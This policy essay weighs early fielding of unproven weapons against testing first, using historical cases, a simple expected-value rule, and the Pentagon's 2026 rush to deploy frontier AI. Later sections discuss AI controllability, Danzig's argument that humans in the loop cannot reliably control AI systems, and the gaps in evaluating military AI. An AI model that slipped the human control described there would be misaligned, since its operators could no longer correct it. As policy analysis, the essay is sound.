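# Wartime fielding of immature military technologies and how those gambles turned out

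## What an immature weapon is and how to judge the gamble

Wartime fielding of immature military technologies means giving armed forces new machines for real operations before anyone has measured how well the machines work in combat. Governments did it with radar, torpedoes, codebreaking machines and jet aircraft in the Second World War, and with electronic sensors in Vietnam. The usual reason is that a weapon delivered next year can't help the people fighting this year. But a weapon with a hidden fault may be worse than no weapon, because its users make plans that depend on it and discover in battle that it fails.

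Peacetime procurement moves far more slowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, expected its major weapon programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. That average, across 79 programmes, was up from about 10 years in 2019. In November 2025, the head of the department ordered cuts to test oversight so that weapons could be fielded faster.

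### Terms

Fielding means giving a weapon or system to forces who use it in real operations. A few hand-built sets aboard a warship on patrol count as fielded, unlike a prototype on a test range.

An immature technology is a system that forces receive before anyone has measured its reliability under combat conditions. Realistic trials can measure this, so a weapon may be mature before its first battle. A weapon can also stay immature through years of fighting if nobody checks its results.

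Engineers often use another measure, the nine technology readiness levels. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) describes a scale that runs from paper studies of a basic concept at level 1, through laboratory demonstrations around level 4, to a technology proven in actual operations at level 9. A technology should normally reach level 6, and preferably 7, before engineers build it into a product. The levels record the most demanding setting in which a technology has worked, but not how often it fails, and GAO cautions that a readiness assessment does not assign a level of risk.

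Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the scale suits military AI badly, because an AI model can succeed as a prototype in the field and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Alignment is how reliably an AI model pursues what its developers and users intend.

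This report distinguishes between two kinds of test. In a developmental test, engineers check whether a system meets its design. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) includes component tests, computer modelling and trials of whole engineered systems in this category. In an operational test, ordinary users check whether the system does its job in realistic conditions. Only an operational test would show, for example, that a field radio that meets every figure in its specification is still too hard for a tired soldier to tune in the dark with gloves on.

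Time to fix is the number of months between a fault's first effect in combat and a working repair in users' hands. It includes any time before anyone notices the fault, as well as the time officials spend arguing about whether it exists, engineers spend looking for the cause, and new parts spend travelling to the front. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) puts the time to fix for the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo at 21 months.

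### What people mean by rushing

Critics often call a wartime weapon "rushed." They may mean that it was developed quickly, that tests were skipped, or that it was used before its users were properly trained. A weapon can have any one of these problems without the others.

Fast development need not mean less testing. GAO reports that leading commercial companies deliver complicated products quickly by working in short cycles, each of which includes tests and user feedback. A large budget or several teams working in parallel can also shorten development while keeping the full test programme.

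Skipping or postponing tests is a separate decision, and the Navy's Mk 54, a lightweight anti-submarine torpedo, is a clear example. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, the Navy fielded an upgraded version in January 2012 to meet an urgent need. Operational testing began only afterward and finished in January 2014, so crews carried the upgraded torpedo for up to two years before testing was complete. The upgrade may have worked well throughout, but the Navy had accepted fielding it without knowing whether it did.

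Training is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the hardware can be sound without it. Browne and Bailey give the example of an advanced AI targeting assistant, which they call useless if its operators have not learned to use it or distrust it so much that they ignore it. More months of practice might help a great deal in such a case, but more engineering tests would do little. When a new machine disappoints in its first battles, the remedy therefore depends on which of the three was rushed.

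### Three questions for judging a gamble

Whether an early fielding turned out well is really several questions, and they can have different answers for the same machine.

- Did the machine work in combat?
- Did it do more than the same resources would have done if spent otherwise?
- Did it cause harm that waiting would have prevented?

Answering the question about combat requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what happened. A gunner who sees an aircraft fall into the sea has some, but a pilot who bombs a jungle road at night has very little. Reports from such bombing missions may reflect what the equipment indicated more than what the bombs hit.

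Comparing a weapon with other uses of the same resources is harder, because nobody built the alternatives. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, gives the example of Germany's V-1 flying bomb and V-2 ballistic missile. Both could do things that ordinary weapons of the time could not, but Lin judges that the labour and material they consumed reduced Germany's conventional strength by more than the new weapons made up for. A weapon can therefore work as designed and still be a poor use of a war economy's resources. Lin also draws on the political scientist Kendrick Kuo, who argues that innovation is most dangerous when a state's military commitments outgrow its resources. Leaders in that position are the most tempted by a weapon that promises a great deal for little money, and they have the least to spare if it fails.

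Losses count as harm from early fielding only if more testing would have revealed the fault that caused them. Some faults appear only against a real enemy or after months of wear at sea, so a military that waited would have met them anyway, while others would have shown up in a week on a test range. Historians therefore have to ask what went wrong, what tests were available at the time, and what those tests could have found.

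### The fielding rule

A simple inequality puts the choice in a form that people can argue about. Suppose a weapon is ready to issue today and the alternative is a further period of testing. The comparison needs five quantities:

- T, the months of extra testing
- b, the monthly gain from a working weapon
- q, the chance that the weapon has a serious fault which those tests would catch
- h, the monthly harm while the fault lasts
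- L, the time to fix, in months

The fielding rule is to field now if

(1 − q) · b · T > q · h · L

The left side is the expected gain from fielding the weapon early. With probability 1 − q the weapon has no such fault, and the forces get T months of use they would otherwise have missed. The right side is the expected harm. With probability q the weapon has the fault, and its users suffer h every month until a repair reaches them. If the forces had waited, engineers would have found and fixed the fault before issuing the weapon. b and h have to be in the same unit, such as lives or ships, and agreeing on that unit may be the hardest part in practice.

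Rearranging gives a break-even point. Fielding now pays as long as q is below bT / (bT + hL).

The following numbers are invented and describe no real weapon. Let the extra testing take 6 months, let a working weapon be worth 10 units a month, and let a faulty one cost 8 units a month. The largest chance of a fault that still justifies fielding now depends heavily on how long a repair takes:

| Time to fix (L) | Highest q at which fielding now pays |
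|---|---|
| 2 months | about 79% |
| 6 months | about 56% |
| 12 months | about 38% |
| 21 months | about 26% |

If a weapon has a 40% chance of a serious fault, the expected gain from fielding it early is 0.6 × 10 × 6, or 36 units. If repairs take 2 months, the expected harm is 0.4 × 8 × 2, or 6.4 units, and early fielding is clearly better. If repairs take 21 months, the expected harm is 67.2 units, and waiting is better. The two cases differ only in how quickly the weapon's owners can notice and fix a fault.

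Longer tests also raise the break-even point, because waiting gives up more. For a 21-month repair, it would rise from about 26% to about 42% if the tests took 12 months instead of 6. T covers only the extra testing, not the 12 years that a whole programme may take. The services and the testers disagree about how often testing delays American weapons. GAO reviewed 454 programmes under operational test oversight in fiscal years 2010 to 2014 and found that service officials could name 42 (about 9%) with disputes serious enough that they may have affected cost or schedule. The count does not include the months lost in each.

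The rule leaves out several things, including faults that the tests would miss. It ignores these because users would encounter them either way, now or T months later. That is roughly right, although early use would also reveal them sooner.

It also leaves out the value of a faulty weapon after its repair. With a 2-month repair, a weapon fielded today would work properly for 4 months before a tested one could arrive. If the repair took 21 months, the forces would still have a faulty weapon 15 months after a good one could have reached them. Counting those months widens the gap between the two invented results. The threshold for the 21-month repair falls to about 16%, and with the 2-month repair early fielding is worthwhile whatever the value of q.

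A more serious simplification is that the rule treats harm as limited and additive: two bad months do twice as much harm as one, and no single failure is large enough to decide the war. That is reasonable for a rifle that jams or a shell that fails to burst. But the harm from a single false warning of nuclear attack could outweigh every gain the warning system had ever produced, so multiplying a monthly average by a number of months gives a misleading answer for systems of that kind.

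The people who know a weapon best, and so are best placed to estimate these numbers, often want it to survive. Lin observes that a programme manager competing for money has little reason to be candid about problems, and that people tend to accept thin evidence for what they hope is true but demand overwhelming proof of what they would rather not hear. Estimates from inside a programme will therefore tend to be too low for q and too high for b, both of which make fielding now look more attractive.

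### The cases, and the trouble with famous ones

Each machine below entered wartime use while something important about it was still unknown. For the codebreaking machines, "combat use" means producing intelligence for forces in the field.

| Machine | First combat use | What was unproven |
|---|---|---|
| British early-warning radar | 1939 | Whether radar stations, plotting rooms and fighter controllers could work together against a large raid |
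| Codebreaking machines (the bombe, then Colossus) | 1940 and 1944 | Whether machines could help break enemy messages fast enough, and regularly enough, to be of use |
| Mark 14 torpedo | December 1941 | Whether it ran at the depth its crew set and exploded at the target |
| Proximity fuze | January 1943 | Whether a small radio device inside a shell could burst it close to an attacking aircraft |
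| Jet fighters | 1944 | How long the engines would last, and how to fight at such speeds |
| M16 rifle | Early 1960s | Whether it would keep firing with the ammunition and cleaning it got in the field |
| Vietnam sensor network | 1967 | Whether sensors dropped from aircraft could tell trucks and soldiers from everything else |
| Patriot missile, against ballistic missiles | January 1991 | Whether a system designed to shoot down aircraft could stop a much faster target |

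These machines are a biased sample because they are well known, and the bias works in more than one direction. The conference paper *All the Ships that Never Sank* argues that severe selection bias undermines the whole literature on military innovation.

Many failed weapons never reach a battlefield, so they never enter a list of wartime gambles. Lin notes that the US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun and cancelled it in 2021 after trouble with barrel wear, rate of fire and electrical power. Other failures are largely forgotten outside the field. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, recalls the US Navy's flying aircraft carriers of the 1930s and the small escort fighters that the US Air Force hoped to launch from larger aircraft.

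People remember successes longer, and those memories shape what they expect of new weapons. Lin traces part of American confidence in new weapons to memories of radar and the atomic bomb in the Second World War, though scholars still debate how much each contributed to victory. People also remember scandals, because a weapon that fails badly enough to kill its users leaves behind inquiries, memoirs and angry testimony. Mildly disappointing weapons are forgotten because they leave little more than a line in a budget. Counting wins and losses among famous weapons therefore gives no usable estimate of q for the next one, but a single well-documented case can still show how long a repair took and whether a cheap test would have found the fault.

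Some records are less selective. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army bought a great deal of equipment outside its normal lists, much of it in a hurry. According to Inside Defense's *Nonstandard Equipment*, a trade-press report on a GAO review, the Army had examined 409 such systems by November 2011. It judged about 11% useful for the future and about 37% unneeded and fit for termination, with some of the rest still undecided. This sample is valuable because it includes dull and forgotten systems. But the Army was judging future need, so a device that saved lives in Iraq and had no obvious use afterwards could have been among the 37%.

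## The case for fielding early and fixing faults in use

Robert Watson-Watt, who led the development of British radar, made a principle of issuing unfinished equipment. "Give them the third best to go on with," he wrote, because "the second best comes too late, the best never comes." Glueckstein (2022), in the Churchill journal *Finest Hour*, traces the words to page 46 of Watson-Watt's 1959 memoir, *The Pulse of Radar*. By then Watson-Watt was calling them his "too oft-quoted slogan", and he admitted that he had at first held the attitude unconsciously. The usual wording therefore dates from fourteen years after the war, but he was already impatient in June 1936, when he complained to Winston Churchill that the Air Ministry was forcing its normal machinery to run at an abnormal rate instead of setting up abnormal machinery for "a highly abnormal need".

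Watson-Watt wanted imperfect equipment early, but he also wanted it tested to find out how imperfect it was. In a summary he wrote the same day, he complained that, as far as he knew, Britain's direction-finding organisation had never been tested in anything like war conditions.

Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, put a similar case to defence contractors on 7 November 2025. According to the transcript in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*, he called an 85% solution in the forces' hands today "infinitely better than an unachievable 100% solution". He wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning he would accept more disappointing purchases so that fewer troops go into battle without what they need. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, supports the same trade-off and cites many commissions that found the existing system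 too slow.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Two months later, on 9 January 2026, Hegseth applied the idea to AI in a strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. If he means what AI researchers mean by it, he accepts that some models will not reliably do what their users intend and judges late delivery to be worse.

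Hegseth tells the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. He sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He lists test and evaluation as a "blocker", along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. He tells staff to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

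He also starts seven "pace-setting projects", each due to give a first demonstration within six months. One is GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to the department's three million personnel. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Hegseth in effect asserts that the left side of the fielding rule is larger than the right for military AI as a whole, but he doesn't estimate q, h or L. His claim is easy to believe of office software that drafts letters, because someone reads the draft and a mistake wastes an hour. It is much harder to believe of software that helps choose targets, where a mistake may kill people, yet the 30-day target applies to both.

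### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Trump orders them to make the most advanced frontier AI models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". They have 120 days to change their buying procedures so that new models from several vendors arrive quickly. He sets no deadline for making each new model available, so the 30-day target remains Hegseth's.

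He also orders agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This is the closest of the four to alignment.
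- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action.

Officials have 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and 90 days to write a computing roadmap that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Trump also orders a training curriculum covering what AI systems can and can't do.

Commentators disagree about whether speed or safeguards matter more in the memo. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. Vinh Nguyen, once the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that Trump treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it.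 The memo's text supports Nguyen in that it requires agencies to pursue both, but it supports Nguyen less on the order in which they must do so. The new buying procedures and the test methods were both due in early October 2026, and no clause requires agencies to have the test methods before they adopt new models.

### How the argument runs

The argument for fielding early starts from the harm that delay causes. Toropin (2025), in *Hegseth outlines new weapons buying priorities in remarks at National War College*, recalls that scores of American troops died from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan because their vehicles had poor armour and suited a different kind of war. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, pushed a mine-resistant vehicle, the MRAP, through the buying process in under a year, and Hegseth said that was the speed to match. In the fielding rule, b is the monthly gain from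 a working weapon and T is the number of months of extra testing. Soldiers waiting for a new vehicle still have to drive the old one, so when the old one is deadly, b is large and every month of T loses a large benefit.

T can also be long. In Washington Technology's *The military's acquisition reform push means 85% ready is good enough* (2025), Margaret Boatner of the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimates that going from 85% to 100% of a requirement can add one or two years. But a vehicle that meets 85% of its requirements has a known shortfall, which lowers b somewhat. The rule's q is the chance of a serious undiscovered fault, and an "85% solution" could have a q of 2% or 60%. In his speech, Hegseth conflates known shortfalls with undiscovered faults by treating unfinished development and unfinished testing as the same kind of delay.

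Delay is a particular problem for AI because the models change so quickly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) criticizes the Pentagon's haste, but it also reports that a single security approval for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while frontier models update every few months. By the time such a review ends, the approved version is out of date, so users have waited a year or more for an old model.

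Supporters also argue that combat reveals faults that trials cannot. If most serious faults appear only against a real enemy, q is low and waiting achieves little. Early users can also shorten L, the time to fix, by reporting faults quickly. Hegseth wants feedback from operators "within days not years" and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". That is more plausible for software than for a torpedo, because corrected software does not have to be shipped overseas.

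The British tank attack at Cambrai in November 1917 gives some support to the case for fielding early. *Cavalry to Computer*, a National Interest essay on military revolutions by the strategist and former soldier Krepinevich (1994), uses it as an example of new technology in its early stages. In his account, nearly five hundred tanks broke the German lines on a 12-kilometre front within hours. This surprised senior British leaders, who had made no plans to exploit so rapid a breakthrough and could have learned only from a battle that they needed them. Krepinevich also thinks that tank breakdowns and unreliable radios, among other things, kept the attack from a far greater success. However, a long drive across muddy fields in England would probably have revealed many of the breakdowns.

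Another argument for early fielding is that users find uses the designers missed, which raises b above any estimate made in advance. Glueckstein recounts that in June 1939 Churchill, then a backbench MP, visited the radar towers built to detect aircraft and wrote to the air minister that the same technique would let warships engage an enemy they could not see. Hegseth is making a similar bet on a much larger scale. GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Another project pairs elite combat units with technologists to look for new ways of fighting.

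But a technology's chance of working differs from one use to the next. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the reliability of frontier AI models varies enormously by task, so a model that summarises supply reports well may be bad at reading a map. If users move it from one job to the other, its earlier success tells them little about whether it will work.

The final argument is that a rival will not wait. "Our adversaries are not sitting idly by," Hegseth said in November, and he called the moment another 1939. The argument applies to any close race, though how far the United States leads China is a separate question. A military that spends months testing a weapon may lose more than the use of it during that time if an enemy fields its own version in the meantime.

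### Krepinevich and the value of being first

Krepinevich makes the historical case for fielding early in his 2023 book *The Origins of Victory*, arguing that a military that first masters a new form of warfare gains "a clear and potentially decisive advantage over its rivals". The Washington Free Beacon's review, *In a War Against China, America Could Be the Underdog*, quotes that line and his warning that "Silver medals are not awarded to those who come in second." One of his examples is Prussia, which used railways, rifles and the telegraph in the nineteenth century and defeated France. Hundley, in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a study for the research organisation RAND, also argues that revolutions in warfare favour the first nation to develop and use them.

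If they are right, the fielding rule needs another term. Let F be the one-off value of being first, and p the chance that waiting T months would lose it. The rule becomes: field now if

(1 − q) · (b · T + p · F) > q · h · L

For the invented weapon from section 1 with the 21-month repair, the limit on q was about 26%. If being first is worth 100 units, ten times the weapon's monthly value, and waiting is certain to lose the lead, the limit rises to about 49%. If waiting has only a 10% chance of losing the lead, the limit is about 29%. Knowing that there is a race therefore does little to settle whether to field early without an estimate of p, the chance that waiting loses the lead.

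F may also be smaller than the line about silver medals suggests. In *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, the historian Richard Overy (2024) reviews the book and argues from Krepinevich's own cases that rivals soon copy a successful innovation. Britain led the world in fast, heavily gunned battleships before the First World War, yet its one great fleet battle, Jutland, was indecisive. Germany's lead in combining tanks with aircraft was short, and by the end of the Second World War the Allies were using the same method with far more tanks and aircraft. The US Navy's carrier fleet imitated Japan's, and American dive bombers destroyed the Japanese carriers at Midway.

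Krepinevich conceded part of this in 1994, when he wrote in the National Interest that monopolies are transient. His claim is also about the first force to master a new way of war, which may not be the first to field the weapon. Britain had the tanks at Cambrai and an early lead in mechanised warfare between the wars, but Germany overtook it. American aircraft dropped some nine thousand laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in 1972, roughly as many as in the Gulf War of 1991. But precision weapons became famous in 1991, when they did about 85% of the damage with 10% of the bombs and missiles, according to the figures in Overy's review.

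Supporters of early fielding can fairly argue that nobody masters a weapon without using it. The value of starting early therefore depends on how well a force learns. Krepinevich finds that US forces have "few, if any" of the characteristics of successful innovators, according to the extracts in Rocky Mountain Navy's *A disruptive path to victory in The Origins of Victory* (2024).

### Speed as a measure of success

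The main objection to the January memorandum is that it counts speed of deployment as success. Hegseth orders "deployment velocity" measures for every pace-setting project and makes them a focus of monthly reports. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech that month that the measures would become benchmarks for programmes across the department. A manager can do well on such a measure even if the delivered model gives bad advice. In WashingtonExec (2026), the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman calls 30 days "an extraordinary pace" for a department that spent years building its assurance frameworks. She adds that the memorandum mentions no controls to make up for the requirements the new board waives.

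Hegseth's defenders can point out that in the same document he also orders measures of "mission impact" and says that decisions about which AI tools to fund or drop should rest mainly on those measures and on usage. Combined with feedback within days, such a system would find bad tools quickly and stop paying for them. L in the fielding rule would then be small, so early fielding could make sense even when q is high.

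The reply is good if the department can measure mission impact, but that requires ground truth and people to collect it. Usage is far easier to count. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that by June 2026 Pentagon officials were presenting a 1,775% rise in AI use as a sign of success, although adoption was still below 50%. People may use a tool heavily because it is good, because it is new, or because their commander wants usage to rise.

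Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the department has the staff it needs. They report that Hegseth cut the staff of the department's operational testing office, DOT&E, roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office responsible for AI assurance has also lost staff. They also say that nobody knows how many objects an AI targeting system identified correctly in the 2026 Iran campaign. The pace-setting projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations, and by mid-August the department had said nothing about their status.

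Some checks still take longer than 30 days. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the release. Security testing can show whether a program endangers its network, but it doesn't measure how often the program gives soldiers wrong answers.

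## The case for proving a weapon first

Kendrick Kuo, whose work Lin draws on, thinks militaries judge risk worst when a need is urgent, yet supporters of early fielding treat urgency as a reason to accept risk. *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo 2021) sets out a theory that he later published as *Dangerous Changes*.

Kuo starts with a service whose commitments grow while its money and manpower shrink, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Political leaders will neither give up the commitments nor pay for a larger force, so officers look for a new capability that promises to do more for less. To pay for it, they cut back older ones. Because they need the idea to work, they interpret weak evidence favorably and adopt the idea before anyone has answered its critics. When war comes, the new capability can't do the job alone, and the service has lost the skills that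 would have made up for its shortcomings.

### The British tank trials

Kuo's main case is the British army between the world wars. It shrank from 3.5 million men at the 1918 armistice to 350,000 about two years later, while the empire it policed grew to a quarter of the globe. The military writers J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart proposed forces made almost entirely of tanks, with little help from infantry or artillery. Fuller reckoned that one remodelled division would be worth at least four ordinary ones.

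The army tested the idea in exercises. In 1927, an infantry division marched overnight and beat the experimental mechanised force to the high ground that was its objective. In 1928, the same division, with reinforcements, fought the armoured force to a stalemate. In 1934, an unmechanised division defeated a larger mobile force by blocking its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. The Royal Tank Corps blamed that force's commander. Liddell Hart had already complained that umpires overrated anti-tank guns, because the flags that represented them in exercises were cheap and real guns were not. The army's final pre-war design for an armoured division had one infantry battalion, but four later became standard.

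In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, British forces began almost every battle with more tanks, infantry and artillery than their opponents, but usually did badly. Their tanks repeatedly charged German anti-tank guns without enough supporting fire. Results improved from July 1942, as commanders brought back the infantry and artillery methods of 1918. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein that autumn, General Montgomery predicted 10 to 12 days of fighting and 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days and caused 13,110 casualties.

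This is good evidence that an army can harm itself by innovating, but the British did run trials. The trials pointed to the right fault, and enthusiasts explained the results away. More trials would have helped only if someone with authority had accepted the results. Kuo also limits his theory to peacetime, because combat gives militaries feedback that exercises can't. Supporters of early fielding can reply that combat led the British to correct the mistake, though in the desert that took about 16 months.

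The case also shows that the fielding rule assumes forces can fall back on their old weapons if the new one fails. If they have given those up, the monthly harm from a fault, h, is larger. For the hypothetical weapon with a 21-month repair, doubling h lowers the highest acceptable chance of a fault from about 26% to about 15%. A military that keeps its old weapons when it adds a new one avoids most of this danger.

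### Danzig on losing control

A weapon can also cause harm while working as designed. Lena Andrews and Julia Macdonald point out in War on the Rocks' *Five Costs of Military Innovation* that drones spare American lives but depend on satellites, which gives an enemy a new target. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, takes this kind of worry much further in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security.

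Danzig accepts the reasons for seeking technological superiority but argues that it isn't the same as security. Militaries pursue superiority by adopting new, complex and opaque systems that interact with one another. He expects such systems to lead to accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, which are behaviours that nobody designed and that arise from the interaction of parts. Having superior weapons may deter attacks but doesn't prevent these accidents. Rivals soon acquire the same technology, often with lower safety standards, so the number of possible interactions grows. He concludes that the United States will sometimes lose control of what it creates, and that nobody can reliably estimate the risk.

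The usual safeguard is a human "in the loop" who approves each use of force. Danzig thinks this helps little, and less over time. According to Breaking Defense's *Why a human in the loop can't control AI* (2018), he warns that decisions will probably reach the operator too late. He wants engineers to build in protections from the start, as they did for nuclear weapons, and rival governments to agree on ways of reporting and containing accidents.

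Danzig's argument supports careful design and contingency planning more directly than it supports testing. Range tests can show how one system behaves, but not how it will behave when it meets a rival's system that no tester has seen. The q in the fielding rule covers only faults that tests would catch, so it excludes many of the accidents Danzig discusses. And if nobody can estimate the risks, his argument does little to help a government decide which systems to hold back.

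The risk that one side's haste could provoke the other's weakens the claim that a race justifies haste. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that an AI arms race exists but warns that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Each side's haste would then raise the other's estimate of the chance that waiting loses the lead, and both might field machines that neither would otherwise have fielded.

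### Why Congress created an independent tester

The British tank enthusiasts judged trials of their own idea. In 1983 the US Congress tried to prevent the same thing in weapons buying. Senator William Roth told a hearing that June that contractors wanted to reach production as fast as possible, and that Pentagon officials did too because their reputations were at stake. Roth saw many benefits in speed "as long as we have an independent check", as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019).

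GAO's testimony *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983) reported that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they performed, and that the data sheets it sent to Congress left out test results and known weaknesses. Scandals included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's test failures. The Senate backed a new test office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

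The result was DOT&E, whose director answers to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the service that wants the weapon. Under *10 USC 139*, the director must come from civilian life, and a president who removes one must tell Congress why. The office approves test plans and independently evaluates the results.

Some members of Congress tried to abolish the operational testing office in 1995. *Operational Test and Evaluation* (Pryor, 1995), a Senate speech by a senator who helped write the law, warned of a return to "students grading their own exams". It quoted Dick Cheney, defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, as saying that independent testing "saved more lives" in that war than perhaps any other single initiative. Cheney gave no count of the lives saved. A later GAO review of 13 case studies offers better evidence for a more modest claim, that the office's oversight made realistic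 and thorough tests more likely.

### What the May 2025 order cut

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and gave officials seven days to end its contractor support. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that the office performed redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

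Estimates of the cut vary with what is counted. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes a defence official who put the previous staff at 94, which implies a cut of just over half. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO counted 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. By that count, the office lost about three-quarters of its civilian positions. The number of weapon programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 to 173.

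GAO reported in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff each had to cover more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. Ending a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They feared that the services could use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding, to avoid some tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts.

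GAO's warning that weapons may now reach troops with undocumented shortfalls rests on what the office's own staff told it. They know the work best but have an interest in its survival. GAO did not name a weapon that had done so, and outsiders will find it harder to spot one. Congress asked for a report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of passing a 2026 spending law, but the office had not delivered it by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The lawmakers' letter adds that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

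### Evaluating AI

In *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan argue that the Pentagon can't tell whether the AI it buys improves military decisions. Researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Jensen and Atalan searched a public archive of research papers and found that benchmark studies of language models rose from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025. Only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. The search could not find classified tests, so the Pentagon may know more than the public research shows.

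Their main remedy is the uplift study, in which people do the same task with and without AI. For example, two groups of staff officers might plan the same supply operation, and the plans would be compared by judges who don't know which group had the model. Unlike a benchmark score, this would measure what the model adds. They write that military AI could become "a faith-based enterprise" without such evidence.

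Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed in 2025 and 2026 were long overdue to go, but they object that it did not build up its capacity for evaluation at the same pace. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. They add that Trump made assurance one of four pillars in NSPM-11 but named no office to carry it out and directed no money to it. A single round of tests could serve for years when military AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, but generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so testers have to keep re-evaluating them.

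They also think that rushing a model into the field can keep it from being used. If nobody has worked out how it fails, its users learn to distrust it and bypass it. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the last two directors of DOT&E before the cuts, draw on their experience to make much the same argument in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. Commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know, so cutting tests can slow adoption. If so, the early months of use that count as a gain under the fielding rule may be worth very little, because b is zero when a system goes unused.

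This is plausible, but neither pair of writers names an AI system that troops have bypassed, and commanders used AI targeting heavily in the 2026 Iran campaign. Kane and Chaudhry also warn of the opposite error, automation bias, in which operators defer to a machine because its advice is fluent and precise. Users who don't know when a model is likely to be wrong could make either mistake, and good tests would help prevent both.

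### Delay and the limits of tests

Critics of test offices say they hold up weapons that troops need, while the testers say faults in the weapons cause the delays. In 2011 Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, and J. Michael Gilmore, its chief tester, reported on 40 programmes with significant delays. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) quotes their finding that problems discovered in tests had delayed 37 of them, and that these delays were much longer than any caused by the testing itself. DOT&E (2014) reached the same conclusion from 115 delayed programmes. The testers had a stake in both studies, but GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), which found serious disputes in about 9% of programmes, also found limited effects on cost and schedule.

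These studies show that testers find real faults. They don't show that troops should have waited for the repairs, since a government willing to accept the risk could have issued the weapon and fixed it in use. Whether to wait still depends on h and L.

Earlier testing would ease the conflict between fielding a weapon quickly and proving it first. The Amphibious Combat Vehicle was cited as a good example in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Its managers expected tests to reveal problems, set aside resources to solve them, and corrected faults after early trials with users. The vehicle then did well in its main operational test. The KC-46A tanker's schedule left too little time to find faults, which was one reason its test aircraft arrived years late. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start and test in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon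 fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

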